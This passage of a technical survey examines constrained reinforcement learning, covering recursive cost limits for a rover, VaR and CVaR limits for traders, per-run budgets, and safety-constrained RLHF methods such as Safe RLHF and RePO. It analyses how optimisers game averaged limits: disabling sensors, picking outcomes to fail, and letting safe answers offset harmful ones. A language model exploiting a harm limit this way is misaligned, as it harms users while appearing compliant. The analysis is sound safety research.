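Stocco and colleagues suggest that their method could also plan under recursive constraints, but they tested it only on ordinary ones. The method doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its limit at every step.

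### When the rover does better without its sensor

As a side effect, the recursive constraint can forbid a rover from taking a route only because its sensor is on. Suppose two rovers always drive through tunnel A, one with its sensor on and one with it off. They hit the same rocks, earn the same reward and have the same average cost of 5. The constraint allows the route with the sensor off, because the expected cost stays at 5 throughout, but forbids it with the sensor on, because the expected cost rises to 8 after a warning.

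In the simplified problem, the rover receives the report automatically when it approaches the tunnels. The recursively constrained rover takes the bypass, the only route without a report, and earns 10. If the sensor were broken, the rover could approach the tunnels, take tunnel A and earn 12. The working sensor reduces the rover's reward by 2, although the report itself carries no penalty. A sensor that was right only 51% of the time would reduce the reward by the same amount, because a warning would raise the expected cost to 5.1.

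Whether a sensor helps depends on the limit. Suppose tunnel B has no rocks, as in the original example, and the rover earns 12 in tunnel A and 10 in tunnel B. The rover must satisfy the recursive constraint, and its sensor is right 80% of the time.

| Cost limit | Reward with sensor off | Reward with sensor on | Value of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| From 2 to just under 5 | 10 | 11 | +1 |
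| From 5 to just under 8 | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| 8 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If the limit is below 5, a rover without a sensor must stay out of tunnel A, but a rover with one can enter after an all-clear. If the limit is at least 5, the rover can enter without checking, and a sensor can only take that option away. At a limit of 5, a rover that is allowed to switch off its sensor will do so, which raises its average damage from 1 to 5.

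Tunnels seems to have the same property. The middle tunnel has a 40% chance of rocks, which fill two steps, so driving through without looking has an expected cost of at most 0.8, below the limit of 1. A rover that did this every time would earn slightly less than 1.5 after discounting. The rover using ARCS, which had to act on its observations, earned 1.03 and did less damage, 0.44 on average.

Under an ordinary expected-cost limit, free information can't reduce the reward, because the agent can ignore it and follow the plan it would have used without it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that is unsure which of several probability models is correct and judges each plan by the model under which it does worst. Free information can leave this agent worse off if it isn't allowed to ignore the signal. The recursive constraint has a similar effect,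 because once the warning arrives, the agent may no longer follow a plan that ignores it.

A designer who adopts a recursive constraint must therefore also decide when the agent must use its sensor. The simplest rule is to keep the sensor on at all times, but that doesn't help if the agent can choose a route where the sensor provides no information, as the rover does with the bypass.

### Blau's dilemma

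Operations researchers argued about the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, described a problem with a chance constraint in which information has negative value, and perfect information is worth even less than a sample. That is, $0>\text{EVSI}>\text{EVPI}$, where EVSI and EVPI are the expected values of sample information and perfect information.

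The recursively constrained rover can reproduce this ordering. Suppose the limit is still 5, the rewards are still 12 and 10, and a new sensor detects half of all rocky tunnels and never gives a false alarm. It gives a warning in a quarter of runs. Without a warning, the probability of rocks is one in three and the expected cost of tunnel A is 3.3, so the rover may enter.

| Sensor | Average reward | Average cost |
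|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 |
| Detects half of rocky tunnels | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Perfect | 11 | 0 |

The sample is worth −0.5 and perfect information −1. The last column shows why. Better information prevents damage, but the objective doesn't count damage within the limit, so the value of the information includes only the lost reward.

*Management Science* published both Blau's example and the debate that followed. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* treated the negative values and the odd ordering as separate parts of the puzzle, and complained that Blau had only hinted at his broader philosophical objections. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* criticized the constraints themselves more harshly. It compared them with models that include the cost of corrective action after a bad outcome, and concluded that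 chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

Others asked whether a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, could replace a chance constraint. An agent that maximises expected utility never loses from free information it may ignore, so an exact replacement would remove the dilemma. *On the ''Bayesability'' of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986) shows that, for problems with finitely many actions, no utility function reproduces the solutions at every level of the constraint if the plan that is best without the constraint can miss the goal. The rover's best unconstrained plan is to always take tunnel A, where it can hit rocks, so this result applies to the rover.

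In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) used a utility function to derive the value of sample information for chance-constrained problems, and in his version the value behaved normally. In *Response to “Use of Sample Information”*, LaValle (1987) objected that the version with a utility function wasn't equivalent to the original problem, so it didn't refute examples like Blau's. Jagannathan answered in *Response* with a counterexample and argued that LaValle had relied on a misstated result. In the same issue, Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

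Replacing the limit with a penalty for damage removes the rover's dilemma. With a penalty of 0.3 per unit of damage, the best score is 10.5 without a sensor, 10.75 with a sensor that detects half of the rocky tunnels, and 11 with a perfect one. If the penalty is below 0.2, the rover drives through tunnel A even when it knows about the rocks, so the sensor doesn't raise the best score, but it never lowers it either. However, the designer loses the explicit limit and has to decide how much reward to subtract for a damaged wheel.

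## A trader under a value-at-risk limit, and constraints on severity

It is awkward to put a number on a damaged wheel, but a bank's losses are already in money. Even so, the best-known risk limit in finance ignores how large a loss is once it passes a threshold. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a given probability $\delta$ over a given period. If a fund starts with 100 dollars and its 10% VaR is 10 dollars, it ends the period below 90 dollars in 10% of cases. An upper limit on VaR is therefore a chance constraint on final wealth:

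$$\mathbb{P}(W_T\ge F)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $W_T$ is the wealth at the end and $F$ is a floor that the trader may miss with probability at most $\delta$.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a trader should invest under this limit. Regulators were promoting VaR at the time, and from January 1998 large banks could use it to set their capital reserves. The trader can buy and sell continuously and maximises the expected utility of final wealth. Each extra dollar adds less utility the richer the trader is. This is an MDP in which the state is the trader's wealth and the market's condition, and the action is the share of wealth to hold in stocks.

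### Which losses the trader insures

In a simplified example, the market has three possible outcomes, and the trader can buy claims that each pay one dollar in only one of them. The good outcome has a probability of 80%, and a claim on it costs 64 cents. The middling and worst outcomes each have a probability of 10%, but a claim on the worst costs 20 cents and a claim on the middling one costs 16 cents, because money is scarcest when the whole market does badly.

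A trader with 100 dollars and logarithmic utility spends in proportion to the probabilities, with 80 dollars on the good outcome and 10 on each of the two bad ones. If the trader may finish below 90 dollars in at most 10% of cases, one of the bad outcomes must be covered. Guaranteeing 90 dollars costs 14.40 dollars in the middling outcome and 18 dollars in the worst. Either satisfies the limit, so the trader covers the middling outcome because it is cheaper.

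| Limit | Wealth in good outcome (80%) | Middling outcome (10%) | Worst outcome (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Below 90 in at most 10% of cases | 118.9 | 90.0 | 47.6 |
| Expected loss, with the same total spent on the two bad outcomes | 118.9 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| Never below 90 | 105.6 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The worst outcome gets worse because the trader funds the extra money for the middling outcome by spending less on claims that pay off in the good and worst outcomes.

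Basak and Shapiro prove the general version. Let $\xi$ be the price of a dollar in a given outcome divided by that outcome's probability, so it is 1.6 in the middling outcome above and 2 in the worst. The optimal final wealth is

$$W_T=\begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi<\xi_1\\ F & \text{if } \xi_1\le\xi<\xi_2\\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi\ge\xi_2\end{cases}$$

The function $I$ is the inverse of marginal utility, so $I(y\xi)=1/(y\xi)$ for a trader with logarithmic utility. The multiplier on the trader's budget constraint is $y$, which rises when the trader has to pay for insurance. The state price $\xi$ exceeds the upper boundary $\xi_2$ with probability $\delta$. This boundary doesn't depend on the trader's wealth or tastes, so every trader with the same $\delta$ leaves the same outcomes uninsured.

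In their main numerical example, the trader starts with 1, the floor is 0.9 and $\delta$ is 1%. The trader finishes with either at least 0.9 or less than about 0.40. Missing the floor by a little counts the same as missing it by a lot, so a trader who is going to miss it has no reason to stay close. The mower's second flower bed didn't count against its limit for the same reason. At the point where the trader drops to 0.40, a trader without a limit would still have 0.45.

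The limit also leads the trader to hold more stock than a trader without one when the market has fallen and it is still uncertain whether the trader will reach the floor. A recovery would then lift the trader's wealth back to the floor, while a further fall does not increase the probability of missing it.

This is a borderline case of gaming. The trader gains nothing from the loss itself, unlike the fishery that crashes its stock to sell more fish. But the trader could have afforded full insurance and instead chose in advance which outcomes to fail in.

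### Limiting the expected loss

Basak and Shapiro's alternative limits the price of the shortfall:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(F-W_T)^+\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Every dollar below the floor now counts, and a dollar missing in a bad market counts for more. In the three-outcome example, the VaR-limited trader leaves a shortfall that would cost 8.49 dollars to cover. With $\varepsilon$ set to that amount, the trader spends equally on the two bad outcomes and has 59.8 dollars in the worst one instead of 47.6. But the trader now misses the floor in 20% of cases, so this limit doesn't replace a limit on the probability.

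In the continuous model, a trader under the expected-loss limit partly insures against the worst outcomes. Compared with a trader who has no limit, this trader is never worse off in those outcomes and never puts a larger share of wealth into stocks. Basak and Shapiro compared losses in the worst outcomes across a range of preferences, horizons and limits. Losses under a VaR limit were often two to ten times as large as those under an expected-loss limit, though the two were nearly equal for cautious traders with a three-month horizon. A VaR limit made these losses only 1% to 10% larger than they were with no limit.

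### Replies about how often the limit applies

Basak and Shapiro check the limit once, at the start, for wealth at the end. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* argues that banks keep recalculating VaR and that this removes the problem. When the trader has to satisfy the limit again at every moment, the trader always holds less stock, and is always less likely to suffer extreme losses, than without a limit. Over a short period, the possible loss depends mainly on the size of the position, so a VaR limit effectively caps the position. The trader can no longer plan to let wealth collapse in selected outcomes, because the position needed near the end would exceed the cap. The recursive constraint on the cave rover works in a similar way.

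How the limit is repeated seems to matter. Basak and Shapiro mention that the optimal strategy kept its structure when they applied a VaR limit repeatedly over time. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) considers a trader who seeks extreme risks. A continually updated VaR limit restrains this trader only if the market's reward for risk, measured as excess return divided by volatility, is below a threshold.

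Another reply is to assume a market with sudden price jumps. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, an investor in such a market moves towards full insurance, which reduces the problem. Researchers also disagree about how VaR limits affect the wider market. Basak and Shapiro find that VaR-limited traders make a falling market more volatile, while Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that they tend to reduce volatility.

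### Conditional value at risk

The mower and the delivery robot had chance constraints too, and these also ignored how bad a failed run was. The usual way to include severity is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which financial papers often call expected shortfall. It is the average loss in the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use this formula, written here for a run's total safety cost $Z$:

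$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(Z)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}$$

The best $\nu$ is the VaR. Suppose a robot does no damage in 90% of runs, 10 units of damage in 8%, and 100 units in 2%. At $\delta=5\%$ the VaR is 10, and the CVaR is $10+0.02\times 90/0.05=46$. If the worst runs did 1,000 units of damage instead of 100, the VaR would still be 10, but the CVaR would be 406.

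The formula also makes the constraint easier to handle. For a fixed $\nu$, the only unknown is the average amount by which runs exceed $\nu$, which is an ordinary expected cost. Chow and colleagues add the running safety cost to the state, so that this excess can be charged at the end of the run, and use a multiplier $\lambda$ for the limit $d$:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi,\,\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}]+\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]-d\Big)$$

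Their learning algorithms adjust the policy, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ together, and provably converge to a locally optimal policy. In one test, an advertising policy had to keep revenue in bad cases above a company's yearly target.

Later methods also separate the search for a policy from the search for a single number. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) does this to maximise the CVaR of the reward. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that learning remains slow because only the worst runs carry information about the tail. At $\delta=5\%$, an algorithm learns directly from only 5 runs out of 100.

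The policy also needs to depend on how much harm the run has done so far. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a ten-step problem where the states with high reward also have high cost. With a limit of 15 on the average cost of the worst half of runs, the best policy that ignores past cost earned a reward of 12.07, and one that uses it earned 14.40. When the limit applied to the worst tenth of runs, the rewards were 9.40 and 13.93.

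CVaR doesn't fully protect the worst runs either. *Risk management with weighted VaR* (Wei, 2018) shows that limits on either VaR or CVaR can lead traders to larger losses when losses occur. CVaR weighs each dollar lost in the tail only by its probability, but insurance against a crash costs more relative to its probability than insurance against a mild loss. Suppose a mild loss has a probability of 19% and a claim that pays a dollar if it happens costs 22.8 cents, while a crash has a probability of 1% and the same claim costs 20 cents. A dollar in the mild case then counts 19 times as much towards the average and costs nearly the same. Suppose also that a logarithmic trader starts with 100 dollars and must keep the average loss in the worst 20% of cases to 10 dollars. This limit would raise the trader's wealth in the mild case from 83.3 to 94.5 dollars but slightly reduce it in the crash,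 from 5 to 4.9 dollars.

Some papers use the name CVaR for a simpler limit on the average excess over a fixed threshold, $\mathbb{E}[(Z-d)^+]\le\beta$. This resembles Basak and Shapiro's limit without the market prices. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* that applying a fixed penalty for each unit of excess solves the problem with this limit for some value of $\beta$.

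### When failure is simply yes or no

If a run either fails or doesn't, there is no severity to measure. Let $Z$ be 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability of failure. For $\nu$ between 0 and 1, the expression inside the formula is

$$\nu+\frac{p\,(1-\nu)}{\delta}$$

This is a straight line in $\nu$, so the minimum is at one end. If $p$ is at most $\delta$, the minimum is at $\nu=0$ and the CVaR is $p/\delta$. If $p$ is larger, the minimum is at $\nu=1$ and the CVaR is 1. A limit of $d$ below 1 therefore means

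$$p\le \delta d$$

which is a chance constraint with a smaller risk budget.

In one version of the one-step problem, trying succeeds 95% of the time and 90% of runs must be safe. A CVaR limit of 0.5 at $\delta=20\%$ allows a failure probability of exactly 10%, so the agent still gives up on purpose in about 5% of runs. A CVaR limit of 0.25 would make the agent try every time, but so would a plain 5% limit on failures. The delivery robot's failures are also yes or no, so a CVaR limit on them wouldn't stop it from staying at the start.

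The same calculation applies to harm of any size when at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs do any harm. The CVaR is then the average harm over all runs divided by $\delta$, so a CVaR limit of $d$ becomes an expected-cost constraint with a budget of $\delta d$. An agent can again offset more harm in some runs with less in others.

When harm is common, CVaR can have the opposite weakness. Suppose the owner requires that the mower flatten no more than one bed on average in the worst tenth of runs. Any policy that never flattens two beds meets this limit, however often it flattens one. The best policy is to drive close by the first bed, then straight through the second if the first is intact and around it if not. This uses only 3.4 units of charge and flattens exactly one bed in every run, on purpose in nine runs out of ten. If the owner lowers the limit to half a bed, the mower stops doing this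 and needs 8.5 units. CVaR does prevent the mower from driving through the second bed after hitting the first, which a chance constraint encourages, but whether it prevents other deliberate damage depends on the limit the owner sets.

### Limits on every run

Reinforcement learning also has methods for the kind of limit that Haviv proposed, which must hold in every run. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) keeps each run's total safety cost within $d$ by adding the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. The budget starts at $d$ and changes like the recursively constrained rover's, except that each step subtracts the harm that occurred, not the harm the agent expected. The agent incurs the normal task cost while $z_t$ is at least 0 and an infinite cost once $z_t$ is negative. Any policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget in every run, and any standard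 learning algorithm can search for one.

Every run must stay within the harm limit, so the agent has no permitted probability of failure to exploit, and a safe run can't make up for an unsafe one. The agent can still cause harm up to the limit in each run. If the limit were one flattened bed per run, the mower would choose the same 3.4-unit policy as before. If the limit were zero, it would choose the 10-unit policy of going around both beds.

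Software can't train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number $n$, which makes the penalty for failure finite again. They used $n=200$ in their double-pendulum task. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more runs with unusually high safety costs, which they attribute to numerical problems. After the budget runs out, the agent receives the same penalty $n$ at every step whatever it does, so it has no incentive to cause further harm or to avoid it.

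In the double pendulum environment, only the starting position was random. Two standard methods met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the safety cost varied widely between runs. Sauté kept to the same limit from every starting position. On a harder navigation benchmark, a few Sauté runs still went over the budget, while the methods with average limits did so regularly. Sootla and colleagues also tried a CVaR limit on the worst 1% of runs instead of a limit on every run, and found that it can leave a significant number of runs over the budget.

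The guarantee assumes that some policy has a finite cost, and random disturbances can make this impossible. Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped kind that most models use, has no maximum size, so it could push a robot into a wall from any distance. If the limit is zero collisions, no policy can guarantee it. Research on safe learning often assumes Gaussian noise, as in the theory of *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which limits the expected cost. A designer who wants a limit on every run has to assume a maximum disturbance, and the guarantee depends on real disturbances staying below it.

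Later methods focus more on whether the agent can still meet the limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) learns from recorded data and computes a set of safe states for each remaining budget. The agent always has a safe action as long as it stays in that set. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a limit for each step in an environment that changes over time. Its guarantees hold only if a safe action exists.

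Sootla and colleagues accept that a limit on every run can be "too restrictive" for some applications. Pan and colleagues' observation that Sauté often stayed in safe places without finishing the task also suggests this. Jiang and colleagues give an example in a deterministic environment, where an agent chooses among three routes with a cost limit of 4. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. If the limit applies to every run, the agent must always take the third route. Jiang and colleagues call this too conservative, because an agent that takes each of the other two routes 10% of the time earns 4 on average instead of 3 and keeps its average cost below the limit.

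But the two higher-reward routes exceed the limit every time, and the agent knows this before it sets off. The extra reward comes entirely from deliberate violations in a fifth of runs. The stricter rule gives up reward needlessly if the designer meant 4 as a limit on average wear, but the cautious agent is doing what the designer wanted if a cost of 5 means that an electric car runs out of charge on the road.

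## Language models trained under an average harm limit

A limit on every run also seems natural for a chatbot, since a harmless answer to one user doesn't undo a harmful answer to another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts with such a limit, then replaces it with a limit on average harm because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Much of the later work builds on this method or uses it as a baseline.

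### Writing an answer as a constrained MDP

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In MDP terms, the model is the policy, the state is the user's prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a run ends with the finished answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to write answers that people prefer. People can't rate every answer that training produces, so a second network, the reward model, learns from a limited number of human comparisons and scores the rest.

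Safe RLHF adds a third network, the cost model, which scores harm. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. The cost model $C$ learns to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d$$

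where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $R$ the reward model's score. Both averages run over prompts and answers. The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of harm, and the training program adjusts it along the way:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\text{recent average of } C-d\big)$$

If the harm penalty has weight $\lambda=1$, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the average harm score is 5 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ by about 5%. When the average is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, which gives helpfulness more relative weight.

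Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for three rounds under an average harm limit. The share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful.

### How safe answers offset unsafe ones

In most of the earlier examples, harm was never negative, so an average limit of 0 would have ruled it out completely. The cost model's scores can go far below zero, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. If a language model gives 99 answers that score −1 and one that scores +50, its average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. A limit of −3 would reject that language model but accept one with 99 answers at −4 and one at +50, whose average is −3.46.

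The credit can be large even when the gain in safety is negligible. The cost model is trained on safety labels like a standard classifier, so its score can be read roughly as the log-odds that an answer is harmful. A score of −5 would then mean a 0.7% chance of harm, and −10 would mean 0.005%. Moving one answer from −5 to −10 barely reduces the chance of harm, but it offsets another answer that scores +5, which would have a 99.3% chance of being harmful.

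The mix of training prompts also affects how much harm the limit allows on risky prompts. Suppose the limit is 0 and answers to harmless prompts score −10. If half of the prompts are harmless, answers to the other half can average +10. If 90% are harmless, answers to the remaining 10% can average +90. Dai and colleagues include prompts unrelated to safety and change the mix between rounds.

### Where an optimiser would put the harm

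For a given $\lambda$, the best answer to each prompt is the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. A harmful answer scores higher than a safe one when its extra helpfulness exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra harm. This is the same condition as for a profitable violation in the one-step problem.

Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with a safe answer that scores −1 for harm and a harmful one that scores +9. If all answers are safe, the total is −100. Replacing a safe answer with a harmful one adds 10, so a limit of 0 allows ten harmful answers. The optimiser picks the ten prompts where the harmful answer adds the most helpfulness. If the tenth-largest gain is 8 and the eleventh is 7, the multiplier lies between 0.7 and 0.8. All ten harmful answers are deliberate violations, because a safe answer was available for every prompt. The cave rover similarly used runs with an all-clear to offset its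 damage after a warning.

The largest gains may well come from requests that the model should refuse. Dai and colleagues illustrate their labels with the question of how to become a serial killer. A full, well-structured answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the helpfulness rankings therefore rewards compliance, and only the harm penalty counteracts this. A harmful answer to an ordinary question usually has no such advantage.

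### Penalising only positive harm

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, sets negative harm scores to zero before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)-\lambda\,\max\{C(x,y),0\}\Big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

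The last term, which Safe RLHF also uses, penalises the model for moving too far from its starting version. In the example with 99 answers at −1 and one at +50, the average harm is now +0.5 instead of −0.49, and making the safe answers safer doesn't reduce it.

RePO splits each training batch into safe and unsafe answers. It optimizes only for helpfulness on the safe answers, and balances helpfulness against harm on the unsafe ones. The penalty $\lambda$ rises whenever a batch contains positive harm and never falls, so a run of safe batches doesn't lower the penalty for later harm.

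Peng and colleagues prove that this problem, with no upper bound on $\lambda$, is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. In practice they cap $\lambda$, at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. A language model that samples its tokens gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so it can't meet the strict requirement, and without a cap $\lambda$ would keep growing. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, RePO penalizes positive harm at a fixed rate. A harmful answer can still be optimal if it adds enough helpfulness, but safer answers to other prompts can't offset its harm.

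Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method based on average harm. The table gives scores from the cost and reward models that also guided the training. An answer counts as safe if its cost is at most 0.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
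| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

RePO produced the most safe answers and didn't reduce helpfulness. SACPO's Llama model was more helpful but much less safe. GPT-4o judged answers to mostly different prompts and rated 72% of RePO's Alpaca answers safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF.

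The RePO and Safe RLHF models differed in more than the rectified penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the penalty alone. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was the public release from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained both models themselves but used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO.

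### Do trained models exploit the average?

A language model can meet a limit on average harm and still give many unsafe answers. The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average harm score of −6.92, far below the limit of 0, but 23% of its answers were unsafe.

However, this doesn't show that the model exploited the average. An optimiser that accepted more harm to gain helpfulness would use the whole allowance and end with an average near 0. This model stopped well short of that and was less helpful than before training. Peng and colleagues also kept its multiplier between 1 and 80, so harm still carried a penalty after the model met the limit.

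Another of their experiments comes closer. It used prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had a negative average cost, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF barely improved safety on these prompts, while RePO sharply reduced the number of unsafe answers. In a similar test that started with an average cost near zero, about a third of the answers in each Safe RLHF batch were still unsafe at the end. The average limit created little pressure to correct these answers. But the starting model already gave unsafe answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training introduced harm to gain helpfulness.

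In a later comparison, the model did not appear to trade harm for helpfulness. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and compared each answer with that of the model before this training. The new answer was safe 96% of the time when it was more helpful than the old one, but only 61% of the time when it was less helpful. These figures imply that about half of all unsafe answers came from the roughly 9% of prompts where helpfulness had fallen. Trading harm for helpfulness should instead have concentrated the unsafe answers where helpfulness rose. The test isn't conclusive, because it doesn't compare each unsafe answer with the most helpful safe answer to the same prompt.

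The arithmetic shows that an average harm limit can be exploited, and the experiments show that unsafe answers can persist even when the average meets the limit. Neither shows that a trained language model gives harmful answers because its safe answers elsewhere keep the average low. A direct test would train two models on the same risky prompts and give one of them many extra harmless prompts. If the extra prompts made that model's answers to the risky ones more harmful, it would be using safe answers to offset harmful ones.

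### Confidence about the average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a model meets the limit on its training prompts only by luck. Its method, HC-RLHF, first trains a model under a stricter constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation must stay within the limit. It then tests the model on prompts held back from training and computes an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the probability that it returns a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$.

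This $\delta$ is the chance that the whole procedure fails, not the share of harmful answers. If 99% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of +50, the average cost is −0.49 and the standard deviation is about 5.1. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average is about −0.39, so the model passes. The stricter training limit discourages such uneven harm because it penalises spread, but it also penalises differences among safe answers.

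HC-RLHF didn't seem to make the model less helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B more helpful than the Safe RLHF version in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged the HC-RLHF version more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also limit average harm, but they replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on $\max\{\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0\}$. Unlike RePO's similar penalty, this one takes the average before removing negative values, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. They acknowledge that their objective doesn't enforce safety for each answer.

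Their cost model also reduces the problem by scoring every answer between 0 and 1, so a safe answer can't get unlimited credit. With a limit of 0.1, for example, at most 10% of answers could score 1, however safe the others were. Human evaluators preferred their language model in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Limits on frequency and on the worst answers

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) teach a safety-trained model a new task under a chance constraint. For each of a set of safe example answers, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give that answer. The constraint allows this decrease to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the examples.

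Counting examples over a threshold gives training no gradient to follow, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller. With the settings from their main experiments, their constraint simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{\Delta_i,0\}\le 0.005$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the deterioration on example $i$. This is a rectified average like RePO's. It implies the chance constraint by Markov's inequality, since $0.005/0.1$ is 5%. It also takes severity into account, which the original chance constraint doesn't.

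In the main test, harmful examples made up half of the training data. With the constraint, Qwen-3.5-4B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.3% without it, and gave harmful answers to 34% of test prompts instead of 55%. The loss of accuracy was much larger in school mathematics, where the constraint reduced harmful answers from 64% to 36% but also reduced accuracy from 63% to 27%. Before the mathematics training, the model had an accuracy of 17% and gave harmful answers to 35% of the prompts. The constraint therefore kept harmful answers near their original level but prevented most of the possible improvement in mathematics. Entesari and Fazlyab mainly compare their method with other defences, not with the same method under an average limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the constraint.

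RAD, the training method in the 2026 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, uses the whole distribution of harm. It ranks the new model's answers and a reference model's answers by harm, compares them rank by rank, and requires the total improvement to reach a set amount. Designers can weight all ranks equally or give more weight to the most harmful answers, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

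| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | Lower |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | Similar |

The gain in safety came from the weights, since the version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. With CVaR weights, the model's answers scored as more harmful on average than Safe RLHF's, but its most harmful answers were less harmful.

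However, RAD's constraint adds up the improvements across ranks without subtracting any deterioration. Suppose every answer of the reference model has a cost of 0 and the required improvement is 10. A new model whose answers have a cost of −11 in 99% of cases and +1,000 in the rest passes, with an improvement of 10.89. Its average cost is −0.89, so an average limit of −10 would have rejected it. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires that no rank gets worse. They report that such deterioration typically shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

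Other methods work at the level of individual prompts or examples. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF as improving the worst fraction of answers to each prompt instead of the average answer. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) places a constraint on every training example and penalises how far it has to relax each constraint.

The example with 99 answers at −1 and one at +50 shows how much the choice of limit matters:

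| Limit | Value in the example | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.49 | Yes |
| Upper bound on the average at most 0, with 4,000 test prompts | −0.39 | Yes |
| At most 5% of answers unsafe | 1% | Yes |
| Average cost of the worst 5% at most 0 | 9.2 | No |
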